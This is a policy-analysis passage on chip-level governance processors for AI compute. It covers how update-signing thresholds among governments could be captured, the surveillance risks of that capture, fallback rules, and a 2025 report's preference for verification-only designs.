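The owner of a chip could set its rules alone, or the chip could require signatures from several governments. Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures for major changes than for small adjustments. But an update can also change who approves the next one. If any three of five governments can approve updates, three could agree to remove the other two and then reduce the number of required signatures to one. A government that gained control of the process once, by pressuring its allies or using stolen keys, might keep it permanently.

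It could then add questions to the published list, or have the processor send out the prompts and weights it reads. It could limit its rivals' training runs and exempt its own. Because the code is open, operators could read the new rules before they took effect. But the 2024 design may block chips that haven't installed an update for, say, three months, so operators would have to accept the rules or shut down.

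In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reassured readers that the processors would be of limited use for controlling ordinary political activity because they would be in data centres, not personal devices. They also argued that a determined government could already order cloud companies to watch their customers. The first argument is weaker now that phones send some of their AI requests to data centres. The second is true, but an order to dozens of companies gives each of them a chance to challenge it in court or tell the press. A government that had captured the key used to authorise the processors' updates could avoid this by signing an update itself.

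They also suggested a set of basic rules that every chip could always return to, such as permission to run in small clusters. This would protect a hospital with eight GPUs from almost any later government. But if the rules contained a mistake, nobody could force a smuggler to install the correction. A permanent ban on reporting to the authorities would be harder still, because somebody would have to define "phoning home" or "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect either in an update.

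The 2025 report concludes that using the processors only for verification, with no forced updates, would best keep the spirit of the original idea. An owner could still bind its own chips to a rule for six months, for example, and prove to others that it had done so. Whoever captured the update key could publish a bad update, but operators could decline to install it. A government could still order operators in its own country to install the update, but those operators could read what it did, and operators abroad could refuse it.
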